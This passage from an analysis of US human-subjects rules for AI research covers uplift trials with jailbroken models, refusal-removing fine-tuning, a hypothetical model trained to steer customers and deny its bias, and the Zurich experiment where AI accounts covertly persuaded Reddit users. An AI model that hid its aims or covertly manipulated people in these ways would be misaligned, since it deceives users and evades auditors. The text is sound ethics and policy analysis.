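In the third addition, the student tests the danger directly by recruiting 60 people with no laboratory training to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous biological procedure. Thirty of them can use the jailbroken model as well as the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results "uplift". In AI evaluation, the term most commonly means a change in human ability or performance due to AI access, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

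This is human subjects research because the student assigns people to groups, changes what tools they can use and records what each of them accomplishes. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions does not apply, because it covers only brief, harmless interventions in which researchers collect data through people's responses or recordings of them. The student therefore needs IRB approval before enrolling anyone, probably at a full board meeting if the laboratory work carries more than minimal risk. The board will probably set requirements such as written consent, safety training, supervision and the right to withdraw.

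*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2025 trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, and the other could use only the internet.

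Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models it tested are also now well behind the best ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on computer-based biology problems, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

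The Advarra IRB approved the Cambridge trial's protocol and all its amendments. Participants gave written consent, trained in laboratory safety, received hourly pay, and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. To prevent anyone from making a dangerous virus, the researchers used a harmless one in the virus-making task and designed the tasks so that they did not form a continuous procedure.

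A separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The board was not fully independent, since two of the trial's funders, including an association of AI companies, each had a representative on it. Hong and colleagues also thank an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews biological hazards. They do not credit the IRB with the decision to publish.

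Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a smaller pilot in which ten employees tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of the five participants with ChatGPT succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it. The laboratory's human subjects board reviewed and approved the study design and protocols before enrolment. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that the law may not require such a review without federal funding, but they recommend it anyway to establish the legitimacy of the research.

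They also recommend choosing a procedure that cannot produce a hazardous material even if it goes wrong. This advice would suit Project A's trial, where a novice might confidently follow bad instructions from the model.

### Medical uses and the FDA

The FDA's separate rules can require board review even when a medical project uses only de-identified data. NIH explains that these rules treat the data itself as a human subject, much as they treat biological specimens. They could apply if the student used the 10,000 chat logs, fully de-identified, to develop a tool that detects depression.

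Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. If a study is testing such a device, it may count as an investigational device. Some health software is exempt by law, including billing systems and apps that encourage relaxation without referring to a disease. Software that supports a clinician's decisions can also be exempt, but only if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the reasons for its recommendations.

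The FDA rules would not cover a separate jailbroken model with no medical purpose, even if the student trained it on the same computer.

### Mixed projects

A laboratory might use one grant to build the jailbroken model from synthetic data in the autumn, hire raters in January and start the novice trial in March. It does not need IRB approval to build the model, but it does need approval for the trial before the first participant enrols. If the IRB refuses, the trial cannot go ahead, but the laboratory still has the model.

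The board can ask about the model when it reviews the trial. Huang says that when participants use generative AI directly and without a fixed script, the study generally calls for an expert AI reviewer to advise the IRB, which makes the decision. For the novice trial, the board could require the student to add a filter, have someone watch each session, or use a safer model. These conditions would apply to participants' use of the model but would not ordinarily stop the student from running an unfiltered copy in separate experiments with no participants.

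Researchers running a mixed project should state in the protocol which activities involve people and which data passes between the parts. Otherwise an IRB officer could mistake the whole project for software development, or a researcher could assume that approval of the trial also covers later uses of the raters' data. Researchers should consult the IRB office again when a new question changes people's role in the project, such as when grades collected to score the model become data for a study of the raters.

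Researchers can avoid most of these questions by using a model to grade the answers. Convenience and cost seem to matter more than a wish to avoid review. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about barriers to research with people. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers rated ethics compliance at 1.6, compared with 2.7 for lack of time and 2.1 for lack of funding. Social researchers rated ethics compliance as a smaller barrier, at 0.67. Researchers in industry and non-profits said instead that their organisations had no formal ethics review to use.

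### Encore and the visitors who did not know

Some computing projects have involved people who, unlike raters and trial participants, did not know about the research. Some of these people are non-subjects, people whom the research exposes to risk but who do not meet the definition of a human subject.

Encore was a system for measuring internet censorship. Website owners added a short script to their pages. The script made each visitor's browser request material from another site that a government might be blocking, then reported whether the request had worked. The visitors did not give informed consent, and in some places a request for a banned site could get them into trouble. *Encore* (2014), which appeared at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, reports 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

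The Encore researchers consulted IRBs several times. Informal discussions with Georgia Tech's board had ended by February 2014 with the conclusion that the work was not human subjects research. In March the team began collecting data with a list of more than 300 web addresses. In May, out of ethical concern, it limited the measurements to small icons from a few sites. After sceptical comments from another conference, the team asked Georgia Tech to review the project, and it formally declined on September 17, 2014. One of the researchers, Nick Feamster, later moved to Princeton, and its board also found, on February 6, 2015, that Encore was not human subjects research.

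The boards' reason was that Encore did not collect or analyse personally identifiable information. That is defensible under the Common Rule, since researchers often can't readily identify someone from an internet address alone. Encore did change what visitors' browsers did, which might count as an intervention. But the researchers wanted information about the network, not about the visitors, so the visitors could still fall outside the definition of a human subject, regardless of the possible danger to them.

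SIGCOMM's programme committee published the paper with a statement that it could not endorse it because of ethical concerns. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) explains that the committee published it as a case study for the field because the researchers had consulted their IRB, which had not flagged the work as unethical. This gave the IRB's response too much weight, since a board that finds it has no jurisdiction has not approved the ethics of a project.

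The researchers argued that explaining the technique to visitors in many languages would be impractical, and that consent would not make the measurements safer. It might make them riskier, because a visitor who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. But asking for consent would have let people refuse the risk.

### The "hypocrite commits" to Linux

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. They used invented names to email a few small changes to the volunteers and professionals who maintain its code. The changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", looked like minor repairs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. The researchers said they told the maintainers about the flaws before any of the bad code could be merged.

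Wu and Lu did not ask the IRB beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on people. After other developers objected, they went to the board, and by December 2020 they reported that the board had found the study was not human research. They also said they had learned not to make that decision themselves.

In April 2021 a member of the same research group sent Linux maintainers more poor-quality changes and said a new code-analysis tool had produced them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones for review. The university suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

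The Minnesota determination is harder to defend than those on Encore. The researchers emailed people, which is interaction, and observed whether those people noticed a flaw. They described their topic as the process for reviewing code, but whether a maintainer catches a mistake is also information about that maintainer's work. Project A's paid raters knew they were judging a model's answers, whereas the maintainers did not know that anyone was testing them. The board considered the case after the emails had gone out, so even a finding that it had jurisdiction would have come too late to protect the maintainers.

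### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment is the closest of the three cases to work on models, but US law did not apply to it. The researchers tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, they used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments without telling users that a machine had written them, according to The Decoder.

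For each post, the researchers randomly chose one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had persuaded people on the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts claimed to be, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one of their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

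A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan before the experiment. According to a university spokesperson in a report carried by the AI Incident Database, the committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The team did neither. The spokesperson said the committee's assessments were recommendations and not legally binding.

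The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and published the university's response to their complaint. The university had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It said that it had no power to block publication and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, since it considered the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and began legal action by sending the researchers formal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The team decided not to publish. The university told Research Live that the committee planned a stricter review process and would coordinate with online communities (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

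If a US university had run the same experiment with federal money, it would almost certainly have been human subjects research. The team communicated with people, tried to change their opinions, recorded the results and inferred personal details about some of them. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions would not have applied, because it requires people to agree in advance. A US board might still have allowed some version of the experiment, since it could have waived consent if it found that the study met the conditions for a waiver. But it could also have required the researchers to follow Reddit's rules as a condition of approval, and that requirement would have been legally binding.

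Researchers can study the same question without experimenting on the forum's users. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Under the Common Rule, a study like that might involve no human subjects if the posts were public and the researchers did not generate private information about the people who wrote them. A laboratory could fine-tune an equally persuasive model that way without needing a board's approval.

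## What a board may weigh once a project is before it

Suppose the student in Project A studies how reading the jailbroken model's answers affects the raters. That makes the raters human subjects, so the IRB has to review the study. Under the protocol, the student will also post the model's weights online when the paper comes out, and several board members think this is reckless. On the usual reading of the Common Rule, the board can require changes to almost anything about how the student treats the raters, but it can't refuse the study because the weights will be released.

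Section 46.111 lists what a board must find before it approves a study. The first two findings concern risk, and the others mostly cover fair selection of subjects, informed consent, safety monitoring and privacy.

### The two findings about risk

*Criteria for IRB approval of research*, in the government's online eCFR, gives the Justice Department's version of the regulations as of July 2026. That version keeps the pre-2018 wording because the department has not signed the revised rule, according to Columbia University's *Human Subjects Research Regulations*. The sentence that matters most for model projects is the same in the HHS version.

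Under paragraph (a)(1), the board must find that the study minimises risks to subjects. The procedures must fit sound research design and must not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. Where appropriate, researchers must also use procedures that subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment, a requirement that applies to patients but not to raters.

In Project A, the student plans to have 50 raters read 60 answers each. If 20 answers are enough to measure distress, the board can ask why each rater should read 60. The student could collect the same 3,000 grades from 150 people reading 20 answers each, but that would expose three times as many people to the material. HHS (1981) advised, when it issued the rule, that a study should put no more subjects at risk than sound science requires. The board would have to decide whether it matters more to limit how much each person reads or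 how many people are exposed.

Paragraph (a)(2) requires that risks to subjects be reasonable in relation to the benefits they can expect, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The raters get no obvious benefit from their distress, so the knowledge has to justify it. A board could refuse approval on this ground if it thought the student would learn nothing new and the distress was likely to be severe.

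Two further sentences in (a)(2) narrow the comparison. Under the first, the board should count only risks and benefits that may result from the research, not those of any therapy the subjects would have received anyway. Under the second, the long-range effects clause, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. The regulation's one example is the possible effects of the research on public policy.

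The board has some influence over the release through the consent form. Researchers must explain the purposes of a study to its subjects, and the board could reasonably insist that the form tell the raters what will happen to the model. Raters could then decline if they don't want to help with a jailbroken model that strangers will be able to download. Even if all 50 declined, though, the student would lose only the rater study and would still have the weights.

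### Where the clause came from

The 1974 regulation did not contain the clause. Committees had to weigh risks to the subject against the benefit to the subject and the importance of the knowledge, as the comparison in the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows. Those criteria did not specify whether committees should consider what other people might later do with that knowledge.

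The clause excluding long-range effects first appeared in 1978, in a report on institutional review boards by the National Commission, which Congress had created in 1974. In its formal recommendation, the Commission asked only that risks to subjects be reasonable in relation to benefits and knowledge. It put the exclusion in the commentary, with the example of research that might affect public policy towards "a segment of the population". It added that such consequences could be relevant to an institution's own decision about whether to allow the research there, and that the board could advise the institution's officials.

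The Commission did not explain why it excluded these effects from the board's own decision. It did write in its commentary that comparing risks and benefits helps the board judge whether it is reasonable to invite people to take part, and whether they will know enough to decide for themselves. The eventual effect of the findings on welfare policy, for example, has little to do with either judgment.

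A year later the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, 1979), the predecessor of HHS, proposed new regulations. It said it would implement the recommendation in full, and it moved the exclusion from the commentary into the draft rule. But the draft left out "long-range" and the policy example, so it would have barred boards from considering any "possible effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", however immediate. It also left out the sentence about advising officials.

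About 500 people commented on the draft, and over a third wrote about the approval requirements. A few wanted the exclusion deleted because they thought it was unclear, while a few others supported it. Many more objected to a different provision, which would have required boards to judge whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate. They argued that boards lacked the expertise and that such judgments could threaten academic freedom. One commenter complained that weighing risks against knowledge required a value judgment that would vary from board to board.

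In the final rule, HHS dropped the requirement to judge scientific methods and left that job to peer review and similar mechanisms. HHS kept the exclusion, restored "long-range" and added the policy example. It explained that a board should consider only risks and benefits from "the conduct of the research" and not possible long-range effects on public policy. The agencies included the exclusion in the Common Rule in 1991, and it remained in the 2018 revision.

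The policy example suggests that the drafters were worried about members voting on political grounds. If boards could consider effects on policy, a member who disliked where a study of policing or welfare might lead could vote against it even if it was safe for participants. The federal *Institutional Review Board Guidebook* gives a similarly sensitive example, research that links race or gender to intelligence. It acknowledges that such findings could profoundly affect policy but says that, under the regulations, boards still should not consider those effects.

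### Does releasing a model apply knowledge?

Nobody who wrote the clause was thinking about model weights, so a board has to work out how it applies to them. On the usual reading, the release of Project A's weights falls outside the board's decision for two reasons. First, (a)(2) begins with risks to subjects, and most people the model could harm are not raters. Second, harm from strangers using the model would count as a long-range effect, so the board could not consider even the risk that a rater would lose money two years later to a fraud run on the released model.

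The *Guidebook* supports this reading. It defines risk as the probability of harm "occurring as a result of participation in a research study", which would not include a stranger's losses. It also says that boards should not count the possibility that research on associative memory might help advertisers encourage arguably harmful buying habits. This long-range effect has nothing to do with public policy, so the regulation mentions policy only as an example. The advertiser is a private company using the research for its own ends, much as a criminal might use a jailbroken model.

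Boards also seem to read the clause broadly. In its October 2022 advice on AI, SACHRP said most IRBs would interpret the clause as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. This was the committee's judgment, and it cited no survey, but its job was to advise the health secretary on how the rules worked.

On a narrower reading, the clause would not cover a leaked or released model. The clause is about "applying knowledge", and the knowledge from Project A is the finding that fine-tuning easily removes refusals. A paper can convey that finding without the weights. The weights are a thing the student made, and a person can run them without reading the paper or understanding how the jailbreak works. If a virus escaped from a laboratory and infected the neighbours, few people would describe their illness as an effect of applying knowledge. On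 this view, a leaked model is likewise a direct product of the research.

The word "long-range" also supports this argument. The 1979 draft would have excluded the effects of applying knowledge whether they came soon or late, but HHS then limited the exclusion to long-range effects. If someone used the weights for fraud a week after the student posted them, calling the harm long-range would be odd. Under the 1981 explanation, boards should also consider risks from the conduct of the research, and a board could say that this conduct includes keeping dangerous weights on a badly secured server.

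The narrower reading is strongest for a theft during the study and weaker for a deliberate release, where the harm depends on what strangers later choose to do with a published result. In either case, even if the clause does not cover the weights, the rest of (a)(2) still concerns only risks to subjects. The narrower reading therefore doesn't give the board a duty to protect everyone else, and the board would need a separate reason to consider them.

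The usual reading therefore has better support. The text of (a)(2) limits the comparison to subjects, the Commission left wider consequences to the institution, and the official commentary treats private misuse of research as outside the board's job. The narrower reading has a reasonable basis in the words "applying knowledge" and in the return of "long-range", but no federal office appears to have adopted it for model weights. A board that relied on it would be making its own argument and should expect the researcher to challenge it.

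SACHRP described the clause as a "preclusion", even though it says what a board "should not" consider, while the findings are things a board "shall" determine. A board that treated the clause as merely advice because of this difference in wording would have little to cite in its defense if a researcher objected.

A board worried about the weights still has the option the Commission described in 1978. It can approve the study of the raters and write about the planned release to the university official responsible for research. The regulation omits the Commission's sentence about giving such advice but doesn't forbid the practice, and university officials may block a study that the board has approved. The official, whom the long-range effects clause does not restrict, would then decide about the weights.

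### SACHRP on people who are not subjects

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) contains the best official argument for considering risks to people outside a study. The committee asked how far boards should consider these risks when they review research on human subjects. It defined non-subjects as living people whom research puts at risk, or probably will, but who fall outside the regulation's definition of a human subject. They remain non-subjects if a researcher collects data about them only to see whether the study has put them at risk.

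The Tuskegee study harmed people who were not its subjects. Beginning in 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably contracted syphilis because of the study. The committee's other examples include relatives of gene therapy patients, who could catch the virus that carries the treatment, and visitors to a student residence that is testing recycled wastewater. These people may not know about the research, in which case they can't take precautions.

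SACHRP admitted that boards had no clear regulatory mandate to protect non-subjects. It found some support for doing so in a requirement that universities have procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". The words "or others" show that the rule's drafters knew research could hurt people outside the study. The committee also noted that nothing in the regulations specifically prohibits boards from reviewing risks to non-subjects, and said that many boards already did so routinely.

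The phrase is less useful to a board deciding whether to approve a study. HEW's 1979 draft required researchers to report problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but its approval criteria mentioned only risks to subjects. The final rule kept this difference. It was probably not an oversight, since the drafters used the broader phrase in the reporting requirement. SACHRP itself acknowledged that the reporting requirement does not state a duty to minimise risks to others.

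The requirement could still matter after approval. If someone stole the weights while the student was studying the raters, the theft might count as an unanticipated problem involving risks to others, at least if the approved study used that model. The student would then have to tell the board promptly, though reporting the theft would not recover the weights.

SACHRP knew that researchers already complained of "mission creep", in which boards take on more and more work outside their original job. It therefore proposed limits on what boards should consider:

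- The risk to non-subjects should be more than minimal, meaning greater than the ordinary risks of daily life.
- The harm should be reasonably foreseeable.
- The harm should be causally proximal, which means that it comes directly and immediately from the research and does not depend on a series of later events.
- Where another body has the expertise and authority to manage a risk, the board should be able to rely on its review or consult it.

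A jailbroken copy of an old, weak model might fail the first test, but a jailbroken copy of a much more capable model could pass it. The harm would usually be foreseeable, since people are known to misuse such models. The committee said that even a harm at the end of a speculative series of events can be foreseeable.

Causal proximity is much harder to satisfy. SACHRP imagined a subject in a study of an infectious agent who infects a relative. The relative's illness is proximal. If a doctor then gives the relative an off-label drug that causes a rare toxic reaction, the reaction is not proximal, because it comes from the treatment. With Project A, somebody has to download the weights, decide to commit a crime and find a victim. These actions come between the research and the harm, as the doctor's treatment does, which suggests that the victim's loss is too remote for the board to consider.

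SACHRP did not apply this test consistently. It said that if a study of adolescent suicides led an insurer to refuse life insurance to the families, the harm would be causally remote. But its table of risks to non-subjects includes life insurance discrimination against the relatives of people in a genetic study, which would require much the same decision by an insurer. SACHRP also thought boards could consider the sexual partners of people in HIV prevention studies, because participants who overestimate their protection may take more risks, though that harm also depends on someone's later choice.

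The HIV example is relevant to the trial in which novices use the jailbroken model for laboratory work. Thirty people would spend hours with a system that may give them instructions they could not have found themselves, and one of them might later use those instructions to hurt somebody. This risk comes from how the student runs the trial. The "knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the study's findings rather than what a participant happens to learn in a session. A board following SACHRP could therefore reasonably require a filter or a harmless substitute task to protect people outside the trial as well as the participants. This is an inference from the committee's reasoning, since the paper does not discuss AI.

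SACHRP's interpretation of the long-range effects clause gives some support to the narrower reading. The committee called the clause "a useful boundary" and said that boards should focus on the direct and immediate effects of a study's design, its conduct or the dissemination of its results. Posting weights is arguably a form of dissemination, but the harms the committee mentioned in this context were loss of privacy, stigma and legal risk, all of which can follow from publication without anyone committing a crime. In its example of research on the brothers of young offenders, a board should consider that the findings could directly stigmatise families, but not that politicians might respond by forcing such families into prevention programmes resembling boot camps.

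The limit about other expert bodies depends on such bodies existing. SACHRP mentioned radiation safety committees, biosafety committees and occupational health offices, among others. None of these is an obvious reviewer for model weights, so at many universities a board would have nowhere to refer the matter.

All of SACHRP's advice on non-subjects applies "during the process of IRB review and approval", when a board already has a study before it. The advice can help a stranger affected by a project with human subjects, but it does not bring any new project before a board. If the student dropped the study of the raters and had a model grade the answers, the board would not review the project and so would not consider its effects on non-subjects.

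SACHRP noted that research on data that identifies nobody can escape IRB review and still harm groups when published. It acknowledged this "limitation in regulatory and procedural coverage" and left it to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, to address the harm. In October 2022 the committee said that its recommendations on non-subjects should also be part of its advice on AI, because much AI research would not involve human subjects. But the recommendations have the least effect on those projects, because no board reviews the work.

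### Wide benefits count, but wide harms do not

Under the approval criteria, a board weighs good and bad consequences differently. In Project A, the student can tell the board that the study will help developers build models whose refusals are harder to remove, which would benefit millions of people who will never take part. The board can count this benefit towards the importance of the knowledge. If a board member replies that the released weights could harm some of the same people, then on the usual reading, the board should ignore the point.

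SACHRP criticised this asymmetry in its advice on AI. It found the same pattern in the informed consent rules, which require researchers to disclose foreseeable risks to the subject but benefits "to the subject or to others". The committee thought this discrepancy favoured AI research because the most important harms of that research fall on groups. It argued that regulated research is a public enterprise, so weighing its risks and benefits should include both private and public interests, and said the present rules give a board only part of that task.

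The asymmetry has a reasonable defence. The board is deciding whether researchers may ask particular people to accept a risk, often for no personal gain, and the value of the knowledge to everyone else justifies asking. The board can decide whether a project's raters are getting a fair deal without adding up all the project's consequences. But this defence works only if somebody else considers the wider harms. Elisa Hurley, writing on PRIM&R's blog as the association's executive director, thought that research oversight had historically tolerated such risks for the sake of academic freedom and on the assumption that scientific review would weed out bad science. Peer review can catch an error in Project A's statistics, but it is not designed to prevent the misuse of accurate results, and it usually happens after the student has made the model.

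Hurley asked whether it was time to revisit the framework and remove the clause altogether. A commenter on her post suggested that boards could already take wider harms into account without a rule change. Under the clause, a board should not count long-range effects among the research risks, but the clause does not require the board to ignore them when judging the importance of the knowledge. If a study will foreseeably lead to people being locked up, stigmatised or denied benefits, the commenter argued, the board should subtract that harm from the study's benefits, which in some cases would make the importance of the knowledge negative.

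This is a clever use of the text, and the commenter's comparison is fair. Many board members would hesitate over a study so badly designed that it would probably produce false results, because those results would make the field's knowledge worse. But the proposal has no official standing, and neither SACHRP nor Hurley made it. It would also leave the long-range effects clause with almost no effect, since a board could count any harm it had excluded as a risk as a negative benefit instead. HHS is unlikely to have kept the clause through the 1981 rulemaking if it meant boards to avoid it so easily.

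The Commission also said in its 1978 commentary that if a study does not present significant risk to subjects, a board should not stop researchers from inviting people to take part merely because the work seems "of marginal scientific importance". Much of the research with raters probably presents no significant risk. A board could then object to Project A only by treating the knowledge as harmful rather than merely trivial, which would require the sort of judgment about society that the drafters seem to have wanted boards to avoid. The commenter recognised this danger. A discussion at an earlier PRIM&R meeting had made it clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

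The proposal also applies better to a dangerous finding than to a dangerous model. Project A's finding is that refusals are easy to remove, and developers may well need to know it. The student can publish that finding without releasing the weights, so the harm from posting them does not make the finding less important. A board that accepted the commenter's argument could reasonably decline to count the release as a scientific benefit, but it would still have to explain why a danger that comes from the weights should lower the value of the paper.

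## The case for IRB review of model experiments and the objection that boards lack expertise

Under the usual reading of the current rules, a board can't refuse Project A over the release of its weights, and it never sees Project B. Some people in research ethics want boards to do more. Others want a body other than an IRB to review dangerous AI research before it starts.

### Who should review, and for what harm

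Most proposals to widen what IRBs consider are about bias and harm to groups, not dangerous models. *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (Chapman, Quinn and Natri, 2025) proposes that boards systematically consider how a study might harm a group, and that researchers warn participants about such harm. The article drew 15 commentaries, and Chapman replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025) that its main goal had been to generate discussion.

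Elisa Hurley, writing for PRIM&R, similarly worries that a tool trained on data from an unequal society will reproduce the inequality, and that often nobody can explain its decisions well enough to correct them. She leaves open whether to delete the long-range effects clause or have another body do the reviewing. According to the Report on Research Compliance (2024), Donella Comeau, vice chair of the IRB at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, wants boards to have "real autonomy" and the authority to make AI researchers change their protocols, though she was talking mainly about medical research. None of these changes to IRB review would bring Project B before a board, because none removes the requirement for a human subject.

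Writers who worry about dangerous research tend to propose a new reviewer. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, notes that people often suggest IRBs for this role, but she designed a separate committee, modelled mainly on biological hazard committees. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests an international body that could require approval before high-risk AI research begins, much as IRBs do in medicine. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want institutions to be able to veto the transfer or use of research that might serve military or surveillance purposes.

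The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, comes closest to giving the work to existing boards. Its 2022 report, *Looking before we leap*, recommends that research ethics committees, as IRBs are usually called outside the United States, ask AI researchers for statements about wider effects on society and review high-risk projects at more than one stage. In a summary with the same title, the report's co-author Kherroubi Garcia (2023) sees "no need to reinvent the wheel". Marymount University's policy of sending all machine learning research to the IRB goes further, at least on paper.

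The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* considers rules to protect AI systems from the people experimenting on them. Such rules would not help people harmed by a leaked model.

### The arguments for a wider mandate

If a retired teacher loses her savings to a fraud run on Project A's weights, the loss is as serious as it would be if she had been in the study. In one respect she is worse off than a rater, who knew about the project and could refuse to join. According to *ESR*, an AI research project with little risk to human subjects can still pose a significant risk to "human society". Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, also observe that AI shifts risk from individual subjects to larger populations. A commenter on Hurley's post thought that boards share responsibility for the results of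 the studies they approve, and that usually only the investigators and the IRB are in a position to consider those results.

Even if all of that is true, an IRB may not be the right reviewer. Many of a board's tools work only if researchers can find the people at risk and talk to them. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that someone who declines to join a study can still suffer a group harm if other members of the group take part. Consent would protect the teacher even less, because nobody could have identified her in advance. The board could still protect her by refusing the project or setting conditions on it, but a university could also give that power to another reviewer.

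Boards already have staff, forms and regular meetings, and university officials can't overrule their refusals. They also review research before it begins. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* compares them with NeurIPS, which in 2020 began asking authors to describe the wider effects of their work when submitting a finished paper. Thirteen papers with ethical concerns went to the conference's advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes. If Project A had been one of the four rejected, the student would have lost a publication but kept the weights, whereas an IRB with jurisdiction could have refused approval before the first training run.

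But other reviewers can also act early. The European Research Council considers ethics at the grant stage, and in complex cases the precautions that researchers promise become part of the grant contract, according to Waeiss and colleagues. A single early review can miss a hazard that appears during the work, as when a model trained on wrong trivia answers turns out to be broadly misaligned. A second review at publication, which the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed, would catch some of these hazards but would require more meetings.

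Hurley argues that research uses taxpayers' money and people's labour, bodies and good will, and in return is supposed to serve the public good. She calls this a social contract, and thinks academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for the later uses of their work. That seems reasonable to ask of a student with a federal grant, but it puts the duty on the researcher, and Hurley does not claim to know who should enforce it. The same contract also gives the public a claim to the results of safety research. If taxpayers are paying a laboratory to find out how easily someone can remove a model's refusals, they have an interest in getting the answer soon.

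If a university relies on researchers to review themselves, as the *GPTFUZZER* team did when it warned companies before publishing its jailbreak method, careless researchers are the least likely to do so. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) contains no figures on this, but it records Benjamin Silverman, the senior IRB chair at Mass General Brigham, telling a workshop that many people work on AI alone with no idea that oversight might matter. Sahoo and colleagues add that an institution that turns down military money or restricts the use of its work falls behind one that does neither. Their evidence is a toy model whose coefficients they chose themselves, so it illustrates the claim without proving it.

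The claim is still plausible, and it is a good reason to require some kind of review, but a weaker reason to choose IRBs. Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind told the same workshop that IRBs review surprisingly few of the AI projects that involve human participants, so requiring review would not by itself ensure that every project gets it. A rule for universities would also not cover companies and hobbyists, and thousands of abliterated models are already online.

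### What a reviewer of Project B would have to judge

Project B is the model that steers customers towards a fictional company's products and denies having any preference. To decide whether it is hazardous, a reviewer would need to answer at least these questions:

- How capable is the model? A chatbot that can only recommend shampoo is a smaller worry than one that can carry out long computer tasks unattended. The reviewer would have to read test results and know whether the tests were hard enough to bring out what the model can do.
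- What does the alteration add to models that are already public? Anyone can download the same base model and tell it to promote a product. A reliable recipe for hiding the bias from auditors might be worth more to a dishonest seller than the weights themselves.
- How secure are the weights? They might be on a locked-down server, a rented cloud machine or three students' laptops.
- Who gets access, and in what form? Outside teams may want to test their auditing tools on the model. The laboratory could send each team a copy or let them query the model remotely, and it has to decide what to release with the paper.

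For Project B the answers would probably be reassuring, and someone who knew the field might clear it in an hour. A board member without that knowledge could easily be alarmed by a plan to train a machine to deceive customers, yet might approve Project A with little scrutiny under a title such as "Measuring the robustness of refusal training", even if the student had chosen a far more capable base model.

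The Common Rule does not require a board to include anyone who can answer these questions. Members' backgrounds need only suit the research "commonly conducted by the institution", in the wording Jordan quotes. Either a machine learning professor or a botanist could fill the place reserved for a scientist. A university could therefore assemble a board able to review Project B, or bring in advisers, but a board can comply with the rule even if none of its members understands fine-tuning.

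Boards are better equipped to judge security and access, because they already ask where researchers keep patient data and who can open it. Cornell University's chief information security officer and a liaison to its general counsel's office regularly attend IRB meetings, according to the Report on Research Compliance. The security officer could presumably judge a plan for storing model weights almost as well as one for storing medical records, but neither attendee would be much help in determining what a jailbroken model can do.

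### How boards perform on familiar ground

Early drug trials are a useful comparison, since boards reviewing them must also judge risks that nobody has measured. Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, surveyed 148 IRB chairs at US medical schools and hospitals. 91% of them thought their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing the risks and benefits of such trials. Yet 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants, and 42% did not call it very prepared to analyse the value of the knowledge gained.

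Those figures overstate how unprepared boards are, because the 38% includes chairs who answered "mostly prepared" and the average score across five tasks was 13.1 out of 15. But the chairs were rating their own boards on medical research, which those boards know best. Scores also rose with practice, from 11.4 at boards that had reviewed no early trials in the past year to 13.6 at boards that had reviewed ten or more. A board that received two or three dangerous models a year would be doing unfamiliar work with little chance to learn it.

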